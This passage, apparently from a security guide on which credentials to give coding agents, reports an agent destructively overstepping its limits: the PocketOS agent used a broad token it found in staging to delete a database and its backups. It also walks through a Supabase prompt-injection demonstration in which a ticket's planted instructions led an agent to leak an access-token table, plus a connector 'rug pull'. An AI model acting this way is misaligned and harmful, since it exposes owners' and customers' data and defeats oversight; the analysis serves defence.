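Lockdown mode has also had a flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) rates it as medium severity and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 of the connector as affected. When several people shared one copy of the connector over the web, it used the first person's credentials to check who had push access, even when someone else made the request. The check could therefore give the wrong answer about which content was safe. A team that relies on lockdown mode in a shared connector should make sure it has a version later than 1.1.1.

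### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts databases, and its connector lets an agent query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by security researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks the Cursor agent to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains instructions from an attacker. The agent follows the instructions, reads a private table of access tokens and writes the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

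Row-level security is a database feature that decides which rows each user may see or change. In the demonstration, it limited the customer to creating their own tickets and messages. According to Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, the human support worker also had a limited role and could not read sensitive tables. The agent used a developer's credential called the service role, which is exempt from row-level rules by design. The agent could therefore read the tokens, which a support worker who believed the attacker's message could not have done.

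Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that the connector "bypasses" row-level security, because the database still enforces it. Supabase concedes that a connector may operate with higher privileges, as this one did. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the rules were in force but didn't apply to the credential the agent held. Even when row-level security is on, an owner still has to check whether it applies to the agent's role.

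Supabase also says that no customer had reported a leak through the connector as of September 2025. This is only weak evidence that such attacks were rare, because each request involved looks like a normal database request, so a customer might not notice the attack.

Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It now advises customers never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. We give this advice a lot of weight because it discourages a use of the company's own product.

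In its current documentation for the connector, Supabase recommends turning on read-only mode by default. Queries then run as a database user that can't write, and the connector disables tools that make other changes, such as deploying code or restoring a project. This would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. But the customer has to turn this mode on, and it doesn't by itself limit which data the agent can read. If the agent can post in a chat or make web requests, it can still send the tokens out that way.

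### How much do defences in the model help?

Both demonstrations show that an attack worked, but not how often one would. They also date from 2025, and a newer model might well ignore the same text, although in October 2025 Meta still described prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all language models. Invariant Labs reports that many ready-made injection detectors missed its attack, but gives no success rate for the attack or the detectors.

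An owner who wants a rate should look for one measured on the model and agent the team uses. The rate depends on how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could change the text after a failure. Anthropic's test of auto mode isn't a substitute, because it used plainly dangerous commands, and posting a comment on an issue isn't plainly dangerous even if the comment contains private code.

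A high rate of blocked attacks can also be misleading. Willison says that security products often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that catches one text will probably catch a near copy, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than 64%. An attempt that gets past the filter may also have no effect on the model. But an attacker can easily file 20 issues, so a defence that stops most single attempts may soon fail.

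An attack that gets past these defences can do whatever the agent's credentials permit. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) still tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. If the agent can't access the private table, or can't send its contents out, the attack fails even when it completely fools the model.

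### What the rule misses

The Rule of Two is about attackers, but an agent can do great damage without one. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that the rule doesn't cover. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. Meta makes it compliant by filtering out material from untrusted authors, but that filter would not prevent a mistaken deletion like the one at PocketOS. An owner who checks only for the three properties could approve a credential that lets an agent destroy the company's main database.

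A coding agent also needs two of the properties to do much work, because the company's source code is private and an agent that runs commands can usually change files or reach the internet. It gains the third, exposure to outsiders' text, as soon as it reads a public issue, a web page or the documentation of someone else's package. A team that applied the rule strictly would have to supervise a large share of ordinary sessions.

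For most teams that would mean approval prompts, but in Anthropic's test people approved most of the dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. We would count human approval as removing a property only if the person sees exactly what will leave the company and approval requests are rare enough that the person still reads them.

Some legitimate work needs all three properties. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of moving private code into a public repository after the session has read untrusted text. They suggest that the owner approve each such action, or that a trusted process clean the material and hand it to a separate session.

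The result also depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool as unable to send data out when it can load images, the session will appear to have two properties when it has three. The same happens if the team counts only approved connectors and forgets the ambient credentials on the developer's laptop. In the shop example, a forgotten chat login on the machine running the agent, together with network access to the chat service, would have made the read-only log connection unsafe from the first day.

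## How much does a connection improve the agent's work?

A connection can give an agent information it couldn't otherwise get, such as an error trace, the structure of a database or the history of similar tickets. It can also let the agent finish a job itself, for example by opening a pull request or deploying a fix. And it can save people the time they spend copying material to the agent and waiting for one another.

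The online shop's log connection gives the agent no new actions, because its credential is read-only. It saves an engineer from pasting in log lines. The only information it adds is the lines the engineer wouldn't have thought to paste.

We know of no study that isolates the effect of a single internal-system connection on a coding agent's finished work. The published evidence covers related questions, so an owner can use it to set expectations but has to measure the connection's value on the team's own tasks.

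### What developers report

The broadest evidence comes from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. For its *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development*, DORA surveyed developers on 15 conditions that might affect how much AI helps a team, and found substantial evidence that seven of them do. One of these is "AI-accessible internal data". Where developers reported more of it, AI use was more strongly linked to code quality and to how effective they felt.

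DORA gives the size of these differences in bands, from "unsubstantiated" to "large increase", so an owner can't convert them into hours. According to a footnote, they are comparisons between people and may not reflect cause and effect. A company that connects its AI tools well may simply have better-organised data or more experienced engineers.

DORA's measure also covers more than connections. One of its four components is how often developers themselves give company information to an AI tool, and DORA's *Survey Questions* lists documents, code and spreadsheets as examples. A developer who often pastes log lines into a chat window would raise the score, so some of the benefit may be available without giving the agent any credentials.

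Other self-reported figures are mixed. Errico and colleagues, who work for vendors in this field, repeat a claim that organisations save 50–70% of the time on routine tasks after deploying MCP. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed less friction than before AI. Neither figure separates connected agents from unconnected ones.

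We wouldn't grant a particular credential based on any of these numbers. In InfoQ's *AI research into action* (2026), Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, similarly tells companies to use DORA's findings as a hypothesis.

### Logs, metrics and past tickets

The closest we found to an experiment on a single data source is a study of fault diagnosis in cloud systems. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models alerts from 300 faults in two test systems and asked for each fault's location and type. They then withheld one kind of data at a time: logs, metrics (measurements such as memory use) or traces (records of a request's path through several services).

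Without metrics, the models' accuracy in locating the fault typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy in naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points. Removing traces often helped, raising the rate of fully correct diagnoses by up to about 7 points. The trace alerts were noisy and numerous, and the models tended to focus on calls between services and overlook other relationships, such as which machine a service ran on.

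These models weren't good at the task. At best, they had the correct location and type among their top three guesses in 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. A current frontier model might get more out of the logs or handle the traces better, so we wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. But the result is a good reason to test logs, metrics and traces separately, even if one vendor sells access to all three as a package.

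The format of the data an agent receives can matter as much as whether it gets the data at all. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) compared an agent that received condensed build and analysis logs with one that received the raw logs, which added hundreds of lines to each step. With condensed logs, the agent had verified success on 89% of 35 tasks, compared with 51% with raw logs. This was a single run with one model, but the gap is large. A log connector that returns a short, relevant extract may help the agent much more than one that returns everything.

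Agents also don't always use the data they can reach. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes runs in which a diagnosis agent with access to a system's metrics, logs and traces often failed to examine all the files and tended to pick the first anomaly it found.

Ticket history can supply information that logs lack. *INQUEST* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,001 resolved bug reports with logs from 27 open-source projects. Of these, 49% named none of the files that the fix later changed. For example, one report described a disk wrongly marked offline in Kafka, a program for passing messages between systems. The error trace pointed to the code that ran into a closed file, but the developers fixed different code, which had let a log be deleted while Kafka was still writing it to disk.

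Sehgal and colleagues built an agent that looks up similar past tickets and the files that developers changed to resolve them. It combines this history with the new report, its logs and a search of the code. Across 26,544 reports, the agent's top-ranked file was one that the fix changed in 68.6% of cases. When the report named none of the changed files, the figure was 52.8%. These results are for the whole agent, so they don't show how much the ticket history contributed, and finding the right file is only the first step in a repair.

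The researchers let the agent use only tickets resolved before the new report was filed. This rule removed 63% of the votes for particular files that similar past tickets would otherwise have supplied. A vendor's demonstration that also searches tickets resolved later could therefore make a ticket connection look much more useful than it would be in practice.

### Actions the agent can complete

Counting the pull requests an agent opens is easier than telling how many were worth having. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 performance problems that six coding agents tried to fix in 582 repositories. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes whose pull requests had closed. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 met their criterion for delivering the promised improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the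 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

Thirty fixes is a small sample, and performance claims may be harder to get right than ordinary bug fixes. Still, a team that measures its gain by merged pull requests could overstate it considerably.

The value of an action also depends on how much human work it replaces. If the agent opens a pull request, the developer saves perhaps a minute but still has to review the change. Letting the agent deploy the change could save hours if the team normally waits for a release engineer, but the worst credible loss is much larger. DORA found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but less stable software, and found no evidence that the extra speed made the instability less harmful.

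We found no controlled measurement of the copying and waiting that a connection removes. Fortunately, a team can measure these with a stopwatch.

### Can extra tools make the agent worse?

Connections can make an agent's work less accurate, at least when the agent doesn't need them. In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave six models standard test problems with and without MCP tools. Most of the tools looked things up in public sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. Accuracy fell by 9.5% on average when the models used the tools.

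The largest fall was in writing code. Song and colleagues put it at 17.0%, but the scores they report fell on average from 0.81 to 0.70, or about 14%. The models differed greatly. On one set of Python problems, Qwen-2.5 dropped from 0.79 to 0.38, while GPT-4 rose from 0.78 to 0.80.

This result doesn't transfer well to a log store. The coding problems were self-contained exercises, so a lookup had little to add and could easily distract the model. The prompts also told the models to use the tools, and the researchers analysed only the cases in which the models did so. The cause of a failed payment, however, may be recorded only in the logs. The study contains a hint that tools can help when a model does poorly without them. On one set of maths problems, GPT-4 scored 0.39 alone and 0.65 with tools, though Claude-4 fell from 0.70 to 0.60.

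The study also can't separate the effect of a long list of tools from the effect of the text those tools returned. We therefore don't know how much just having tools available worsens a current model's performance. Switching off the tools a task doesn't need still seems sensible, since it takes little effort and usually saves tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and providers charge for.

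### What tool descriptions cost

A connector's tool descriptions take up space in the model's context. Errico and colleagues cite a 2025 count of over 90 tools in GitHub's connector, with descriptions that used more than 46,000 tokens. That is about 500 tokens per tool. At that rate, the two tools needed to summarise a repository's issues would take about 1,000 tokens, and the 41 tools in GitHub's default list would take about 21,000.

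Loading tools on demand can avoid most of this token use. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes Anthropic's tool search, which loads definitions when they are needed instead of putting them all in the context at the start. With such a feature, the 46,000 tokens are no longer added to every session, though the agent still has to read the definitions it loads. We haven't found a new measurement of the GitHub connector with tool search turned on.

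A second approach is "code mode", in which the agent writes a short program that calls the tools. Intermediate data stays in the program, so the model doesn't have to read 5,000 log lines to count the errors in them. *Beyond Plain MCP* cites a controlled comparison in which restricting a coding agent to this approach reduced costs without changing how many tasks it passed. In the paper's own experiments, telling the agent what form each tool's results would take changed success by up to 40 points for some agents but made no such difference for others.

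The effect of a connection also depends on the program that runs the model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP with ordinary command-line tools on one software task. With MCP, Claude Code used 43% fewer input tokens than with command-line tools, while Codex used 16 times as many. The Claude Code figure comes from only five completed runs, and the study calls the comparison inconclusive. Owners can check the token count on their team's own bill.

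### A two-week trial

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its log connection is worth keeping. Its engineers handle about 40 reports of failed payments in two weeks. They currently search the logs themselves and paste whatever looks relevant into the agent. The trial should compare the connection with this practice, because an agent with no logs would be an unrealistically weak baseline.

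1. Assign 20 reports to each condition from a shuffled list, before anyone reads them. Otherwise, engineers may save the difficult ones for the connected agent.
2. Keep the model, the instructions and the engineers the same. In the sessions without the connection, make sure the agent can't reach the logs through an ambient credential.
3. Decide in advance what counts as a completed task. Here, the agent has to identify the cause, and a fix based on its explanation has to make the failing payment succeed.
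4. Record all human minutes until the problem is fixed, including searching, pasting, answering the agent's questions, checking its work and finishing the tasks it failed.
5. For each log search the agent makes, ask whether the result changed the outcome. We would count it only if the agent's correct explanation depends on something it could not have learned elsewhere. Someone who didn't request the connection should make this judgement.

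The trial sessions should have the same restrictions as the proposed connection. If the shop plans to let the agent reach only the logs and the model, a trial with open internet access would not measure the value of that connection.

A team that is new to coding agents should wait before running the trial. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months of adopting AI, so the whole trial could fall within it. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese summary of the same research, attributes the dip to learning new ways of working, checking more generated code, and delays in testing and approval. A team that already uses the agent has less to learn from adding one connection, but it should still treat the first day or two as practice and leave them out of the results.

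If the team gets too few tasks in two weeks, it can replay old ones. It gives the agent the code as it was before each fix and runs the same task with and without the connection. As in Sehgal and colleagues' study, the agent must not see the fix or any later tickets. A replay measures how many tasks the agent completes, but not how much time people save, because the engineers already know the answers.

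### From minutes to a monthly value

The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

| Result for 20 tasks each | Without the connection | With the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 11 | 14 |
| Average human minutes per task | 48 | 33 |
| Log searches by the agent | 0 | 130 |
| Searches that changed the outcome | 0 | 22 |

The connection saves 15 minutes per task. At 80 tasks a month and $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute, that is worth 80 × 15 × $1.50 = $1,800 a month. Suppose the extra model use costs $0.50 per task, or $40 a month, and an engineer spends two hours a month maintaining the connector, which costs $180. The net value is then $1,800 − $40 − $180 = $1,580 a month.

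Adding a separate value for the three additional completed tasks would count the same benefit twice, because the average already includes the minutes an engineer spends finishing the job when the agent fails. If the shop also loses sales while a payment problem lasts, it can record how long each problem stays open and add the value of fixing it sooner.

The $1,580 estimate is less certain than it looks. If the time per task has a standard deviation of 25 minutes in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the saving is 15 ± 16 minutes, or from −1 to 31. The monthly value could then range from a loss of $340 to a gain of $3,500. With twice as many tasks and the same average saving, the interval would shrink to roughly 4 to 26 minutes. We would give the whole range to whoever weighs the value against the risk, because a connection that looks worthwhile at $3,500 a month may not be at $300.

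The count of useful searches helps to explain the average. If 19 of the 22 searches that mattered were in the payment service's error log, most of the value comes from a small part of the log store, and a credential limited to that part might preserve it. If people saved time even though hardly any search changed the outcome, the saving probably comes from no longer having to copy log entries to the agent by hand.

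The measured saving depends on which other connections the agent already had. If separate trials show that logs save 15 minutes per task and ticket history saves 10, the two together might save only 18, because both often point to the same cause. A team that already has logs connected should test ticket history with logs switched on in both groups, and credit it with only the 3 additional minutes.

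## Can a narrower connection keep most of the value?

Suppose 19 of the 22 log searches that changed the outcome in the shop's trial were in the payment service's error log. If the time saved is proportional to the number of useful searches, a credential for that log alone would keep 19/22, or about 86%, of the $1,800 monthly saving. After the same $220 in costs, the shop would gain about $1,335 a month instead of $1,580. It would give up about $245 a month to keep the agent out of every other service's logs.

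An owner usually has several options between refusing a connection and granting full access. The table lists them roughly from least to most exposure.

| Form of access | How it works | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted extract | A person copies the relevant lines into the session | Access to anything else | Secrets in the copied lines | A few minutes each time |
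| Schema without rows | The agent sees the names and types of tables and columns | Disclosure of records | Names that reveal plans or sensitive features | An export after each change |
| Masked copy | Invented values replace personal and secret ones | Disclosure of those values; damage to the original | Anything the masking missed | Masking rules and regular refreshes |
| Staging system | The agent works on a separate version of the product | Damage to live data | Real data or production keys left in staging | A second system to maintain |
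| Read-only replica | The agent queries a continuously updated copy of the live database | Changes to live data | Disclosure of every row the account can read | Another server and a restricted account |
| Narrow, short-lived token | The system issues a credential for chosen operations and a limited time | Access elsewhere or after expiry | Theft or misuse before expiry | A way to issue tokens for each task |
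| Broker | A separate program holds the credential and forwards permitted requests | Theft of the credential | Misuse of permitted requests | Rules to write, test and maintain |
| Direct write access | The agent holds a credential that can change the live system | Only what lies outside the credential's scope | Any mistake or attack within that scope | Little at first, possibly a lot of repair later |

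The order depends on how well each form is set up. A token that can read only one project's issues exposes less than a replica containing every customer record. A broker comes after the narrow token because the broker often holds a broader, longer-lived credential, so a gap in its rules can expose more.

### Working without the live system

The shop's engineers already use the first form when they paste log lines into a session. It suits a problem that comes up twice a year, because copying a few lines takes less work than creating, reviewing and later withdrawing a credential, but at 80 tasks a month the copying becomes a lot of work.

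A schema is often enough for writing code. To add a refund report to the shop's admin page, the agent can write the database query from the column names and types. A developer can then run the query and give the agent the error message or the row count. But the agent won't notice if half the refund dates are empty, so the developer has to check the data for problems.

A masked copy lets the agent find such problems itself. Good masking replaces a value with the same invented one wherever it appears, so the agent can still match a customer to an order. Free text is harder to mask because customers type phone numbers into delivery notes. A combination of ordinary fields, such as a postcode and a birth date, may also identify someone.

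In a staging system, the agent can read data and also make changes, such as altering a database table, and try again if something breaks. Staging protects the live product only if nothing the agent can reach from there gives it access to production. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it found a Railway token that covered the whole account.

The shop can use its trial to find out how little access the agent needs. For each of the 22 useful searches, an engineer can check whether a masked log would have given the same answer. An expired certificate or a rejected currency code still shows up in a log that replaces customers' email addresses with fake ones. If 20 of the 22 searches still work, the shop has little reason to show the agent real addresses.

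### Read-only access can still reveal secrets

A mistaken query on a replica can't change an order, and a slow one is less likely to hold up customers. The replica doesn't replace a backup, because a table deleted on the live server will normally disappear from the replica soon after.

Read-only access is still risky because the agent can leak what it reads. Surapani and colleagues therefore include reads among the tool calls that need authorization, even though writes usually have more serious consequences.

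Read-only access can also expose credentials that let the agent write. An application may log complete web requests, including the tokens in them, and the settings page of a deployment account may show the database password. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects use in their automated builds. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) reports that the altered component printed API keys, package-publishing tokens and private keys into build logs, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories. An agent with read-only access to such a log could find a token that lets it publish packages.

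Before connecting a log store, the owner can search it for credentials, stop the application from recording them, and replace any found. Deleting the log line isn't enough, because anyone who has already read a credential can keep using it until it is replaced.

### What a broker can and can't stop

Moazen and colleagues built and tested a broker for GitHub Actions, the service that runs automated builds and tests on GitHub. They didn't design it for AI agents, but the problem is similar. A build job has several steps, often written by strangers, and every step can use the job's GitHub token. A step that only needs to list changed files may therefore be able to approve a pull request.

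Granite, a broker, keeps the real GitHub token away from the steps. It gives each step an identifier that GitHub wouldn't accept. When a step makes a request, Granite checks it against that step's permissions, replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request. To write the rules, a developer runs Granite in a mode that records which permissions each step uses, then reviews the record before turning on enforcement.

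Moazen and colleagues reproduced 10 attacks that succeeded on GitHub's ordinary software, and Granite blocked all of them. Some of the attacks tried to read the real token, reuse another step's identifier or bypass the broker. Granite made steps take 7.9% longer on average. Of 48 real jobs, 39 ran with and without Granite, eight failed either way, and Granite blocked one because the job needed a kind of access that could have let it escape its container.

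But a broker can't check why a request was made. Granite can't stop a step from misusing a permission that the rules allow. A malicious step can also change a file that a later step, using its own write permission, saves to the repository. A broker that lets a coding agent comment on public issues will forward a comment containing private code unless it also checks the text. A broker that forwards any database query leaves the agent with nearly all the power of the database account.

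Granite also handles only the job's own GitHub token, so other keys in the job remain exposed. An owner who puts a broker in front of the issue tracker should remove any older token from the developer's laptop, because the agent may still be able to use it to bypass the broker.

Some products keep keys in a protected store, called a vault, but don't act as a broker. The security company Astrix offers a program that fetches a key from a vault when a connector starts and puts it in the connector's environment variables. This keeps the key out of settings files, but the connector still receives the real key, and other programs running under the same user may be able to read it. The key's scope and lifetime are also unchanged.

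Ganesan proposes keeping the agent's keys in secure hardware and having a person sign a statement of what the agent may do with them. His design would make stolen credentials much less useful, but he has not fully implemented it. He also accepts that an attacker could still misuse the services the statement permits.

The connector itself may need limits. Many local connectors run with all the privileges of the user who starts them, so a maps connector could read the user's SSH keys. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each connector a list of the files, network addresses and other resources it may use, and blocks everything else. The researchers generated such lists automatically and sent 96 to the connectors' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes. Enforcing the lists added only 0.6 milliseconds on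 average, but it can't stop an attack that uses only what the list allows.

### Why narrow credentials are often missing

Many connectors expect a static key, which works until someone replaces or revokes it. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* reports that 53% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers relied on static keys or tokens (Skverer, 2025). Ganesan cites the same count.

These percentages are rough. Astrix collected README files from GitHub, favouring projects with many stars, and used a language model to classify the credentials the files mentioned. Skverer says the finding that 88% of the servers required credentials is probably inaccurate, and the model classified 26.4% of the servers as "unknown". The count is also based only on what the README files mention, so it doesn't measure how companies configure the connectors they run.

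Newer counts cover different groups of servers:

| Count | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Astrix, October 2025 | 5,205 open-source projects | 8.5% used OAuth |
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) | 7,973 remote servers | 30.45% used OAuth, 29% a static token or key, and 40.55% no authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* (2026) | 414 servers reachable from the internet | 91.8% did not use OAuth |

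The rise from 8.5% to 30% isn't evidence of progress, because Astrix looked mainly at the credentials a connector needs for the system behind it, while the two later studies tested what an agent has to present to the connector. A connector can require a secure OAuth login from the agent and still use an administrator's password for the database.

The missing authentication is a separate danger. *Exposed by Design* found 687 tools for running system commands that were open to anyone who could reach the server. Giving such a connector a narrow credential limits what a stranger can do in the connected system, but the stranger can still run commands on the machine that hosts the connector.

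Static keys persist partly because connectors have to use whatever credentials the connected system accepts. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services don't support OAuth, so their connectors ask for long-term keys. Skverer also recalls that thousands of developers followed the first sample connectors, which used classic GitHub tokens and ordinary database passwords. McCaffrey (2026) says the July 2026 version of MCP strengthens authentication, but a protocol update can't add fine-grained permissions to a service that has none.

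Owners of internal systems have more control than users of an outside service. If a connector accepts only a database username and password, the database's owner can create an account for it that can read only three tables. The password is still static and someone could steal it, but the thief could read only those tables.

### Access that expires

Temporary access ends without anyone having to remember to revoke it. If Crane's token had expired after he finished with the domain names, it would no longer have worked when the PocketOS agent found it.

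A short token lifetime is no substitute for a narrow scope, because it protects much less against a mistake made while the token is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a one-minute token would have lasted long enough to allow it.

It also creates work, because if a token lasts one hour and the task takes three, a program has to issue new tokens. If that program issues one whenever the agent requests it, the agent has permanent access in practice. The program should check that the task is still open and refuse any scope the owner hasn't approved for that task.

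### How much access goes unused?

Another way to narrow access is to record which permissions the agent uses and remove the rest. In support of this, Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that identities used only 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The two figures measure different things, and both predate today's coding agents.

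The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. More than 60% of identities (people or programs with cloud accounts) had used none of their permissions in 90 days, and more than half were "super admins" with every permission. The major cloud platforms had over 40,000 permissions between them, so someone who held them all and used 400 would have used about 1% of them. Most of the unused permissions might belong to services that the company never used.

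Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) says that only 2% of 51,000 granted permissions were used in 2023. The reports describe the calculation differently, so they don't establish a trend. Microsoft sold a product for finding unused permissions. The gap between granted and used permissions is probably still large in most companies, but an owner can't use these percentages to work out how much of a particular credential is safe to remove.

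The 99.8% figure reflects GitHub's default permissions at the time. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are files that tell GitHub Actions what to run. A workflow could then write to its repository unless the file said otherwise, and only about 900 files set any permissions. The researchers counted write access as excessive because automated builds generally shouldn't change source code, but they didn't test whether each workflow needed it.

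Koishybayev and colleagues also found their repositories through activity that GitHub's automated account had recorded between 2019 and July 2021. This skews their sample towards workflows that interact with the repository, some of which may have had a good reason to write to it.

Moazen and colleagues come closer to measuring unnecessary access. In workflows collected in October 2026 for the current version of their paper, 46.3% of 12,915 jobs gave at least one step a permission that only another step needed. They ran 39 of the affected jobs and found such a step in 38, but in only 14 after excluding three permissions to read material that is already public in a public repository. An owner cutting permissions should start with those that allow writing or expose private data.

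Records of use can also make a necessary permission look unnecessary. For example, the component that lists changed files needs to read pull requests when one triggers the job, but not when someone pushes code directly, so a record that covers only direct pushes would not show the need. Similarly, a record of two quiet weeks would miss any permission used only for the end-of-year accounts. The observation period should cover every kind of task the agent has to do, and the agent's team needs a quick way to ask for a permission back.

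### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", which combines temporary access with pruning. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request others from an "envelope", a larger set that the owner has approved in advance. A ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations, no matter who requests them. Each extra permission is a lease that expires automatically, and the agent can give it back early.

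Extra permissions use points from a budget that refills over time. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, permission to read uses 1 point a minute, permission to write uses 3 and permission to administer uses 9. More powerful permissions also have shorter maximum leases, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

The price rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. The system multiplies the cost by 1/(1−φ), where φ is the share of the combination's properties that the session already has. For the three properties in the Rule of Two, this gives:

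- with one property, φ = 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5;
- with two properties, φ = 2/3 and the multiplier is 3;
- with all three, φ = 1, so the multiplier would be infinite and the system refuses the request.

Suppose an agent has read public issues, which gives it the first property, and now has to fix a build in the public repository. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Permission to write would add the second property, so reading and writing together would use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute. In the simulation, the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six minutes and returns them. This uses 93 points, including a small addition for the repeated request. Asking for both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

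The budget offers less protection against an attack. In the simulated attack described earlier, the hijacked agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget was too small for another. It kept access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy the code. Only the ceiling prevented the leak. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can take seconds and recommend putting irreversible operations behind the ceiling or requiring approval each time.

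Nobody has yet published a field test of the elastic least privilege proposal. The simulation can't show whether real agents would save their points or still finish their work. In the separate test of privilege labels, the labels alone mostly delayed agents' use of powerful tools, which makes it doubtful that agents will respond to prices as intended.

The agent could still use a forgotten token on the laptop without penalty or limit. But teams can already use the simpler parts of this approach. They can start with a small baseline of access, write down what the agent may request and what it may never combine, and issue temporary tokens, for example through a GitHub App.

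### When to reconsider a connection

An approval applies to a particular agent doing a particular job. Four kinds of change should prompt the owner to decide again.

When the agent switches to a new model, the old model's track record may not apply, so the owner can suspend write access until the team has repeated a few representative tasks with the new one, including a task with a failed login.

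A connector update may add a tool that can send messages or delete records because the existing credential already permits it. A connector can also change the description of an existing tool. Bühler and colleagues describe a "rug pull", in which a connector behaves well until users trust it, then changes a description to give the model harmful instructions. Teams should pin the connector's version where they can, compare the tools and their descriptions before updating, and keep new tools switched off until someone has reviewed them.

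When the shop's log agent starts answering support tickets, its old approval should end, so the approval should name the permitted task and have an end date. A quarterly expiry would at least remind the owner of the connection.

Microsoft counts an identity as inactive after 90 days without use, which is a reasonable upper limit for keeping an agent's unused credential. For write access, 30 days may be better, unless the credential is for a known seasonal job. Once a credential reaches the limit, the owner can revoke it and issue a new one if the need returns. If an agent repeatedly requests the same temporary permission, the owner can consider adding it to the baseline, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that frequent use shows the agent needs the permission without showing that it is safe to hold permanently.

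## How should value be weighed against exposure?

The online shop now has several possible forms of access for each system and a rough monthly value for each. To choose between them, it has to set that value against what could go wrong. Some credentials should fail before anyone does any arithmetic. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Refuse any credential that can grant further access, destroy the only backup, or complete the dangerous combination of outsiders' text, private data and a way to send data out or change something.
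2. For each remaining form of access, estimate the monthly value and the losses it could cause.
3. Choose the form that leaves the most value after subtracting the expected loss.
4. Check the chosen connections together, because two that pass separately may complete the dangerous combination in one session.

### Refusals that no value overrides

In each of the three refusals, the calculation would need a number that the owner can't sensibly supply.

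An agent whose credential lets it create accounts, change roles or read a store of passwords can reach any system those open. The owner would have to estimate the worst loss across all of those systems, and the owner of one system rarely knows enough to do that. Parkinson and colleagues mention that Amazon Web Services sorts every action into five classes, one of which is "Permissions management", so an owner there can start by refusing that whole class. But some ordinary write permissions also let an agent grant access, for example by rewriting a program that has administrator rights.

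Estimates of the worst credible loss leave out whatever someone can restore, so a credential that can destroy the only backup makes every other estimate unreliable. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the database and the backups that Crane knew about. An agent should not have such a credential until there is a second copy that the credential can't touch and someone has restored from it.

The probability of a leak through the dangerous combination is hard to estimate from past incidents, because accidents happen at some rate but an attacker chooses when to act. Once someone has posted an issue whose instructions work on the shop's agent, a leak could be close to certain in the next session that reads it, no matter how few incidents there were the year before. The refusal doesn't apply if a person checks everything that leaves the company.

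Parkinson and colleagues build the same order into their scheme. The system checks a request against the forbidden combinations before calculating a price, and a forbidden request stays blocked even if the owner has approved extra budget. The organisation's security function sets these limits and the owner sets the rest. That seems wise, because the team that saves time shouldn't also be able to waive the rule.

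A team that manages cloud accounts can get the agent's help with granting access without giving it an administrator's key. The agent can draft the change to a role, and a person can read it and apply it. This fails if the company's systems apply every merged change automatically and the agent can merge its own changes, because the agent can then grant access without the key.

### Expected loss and break-even probability

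Expected loss is the sum, over everything that could go wrong, of each event's probability times its cost:

expected loss = p<sub>1</sub> × L<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> × L<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose the shop is considering giving the agent write access to its production database, which holds orders and customer records. It might list three events, with invented numbers:

| Event | Chance per month | Loss | Expected loss per month |
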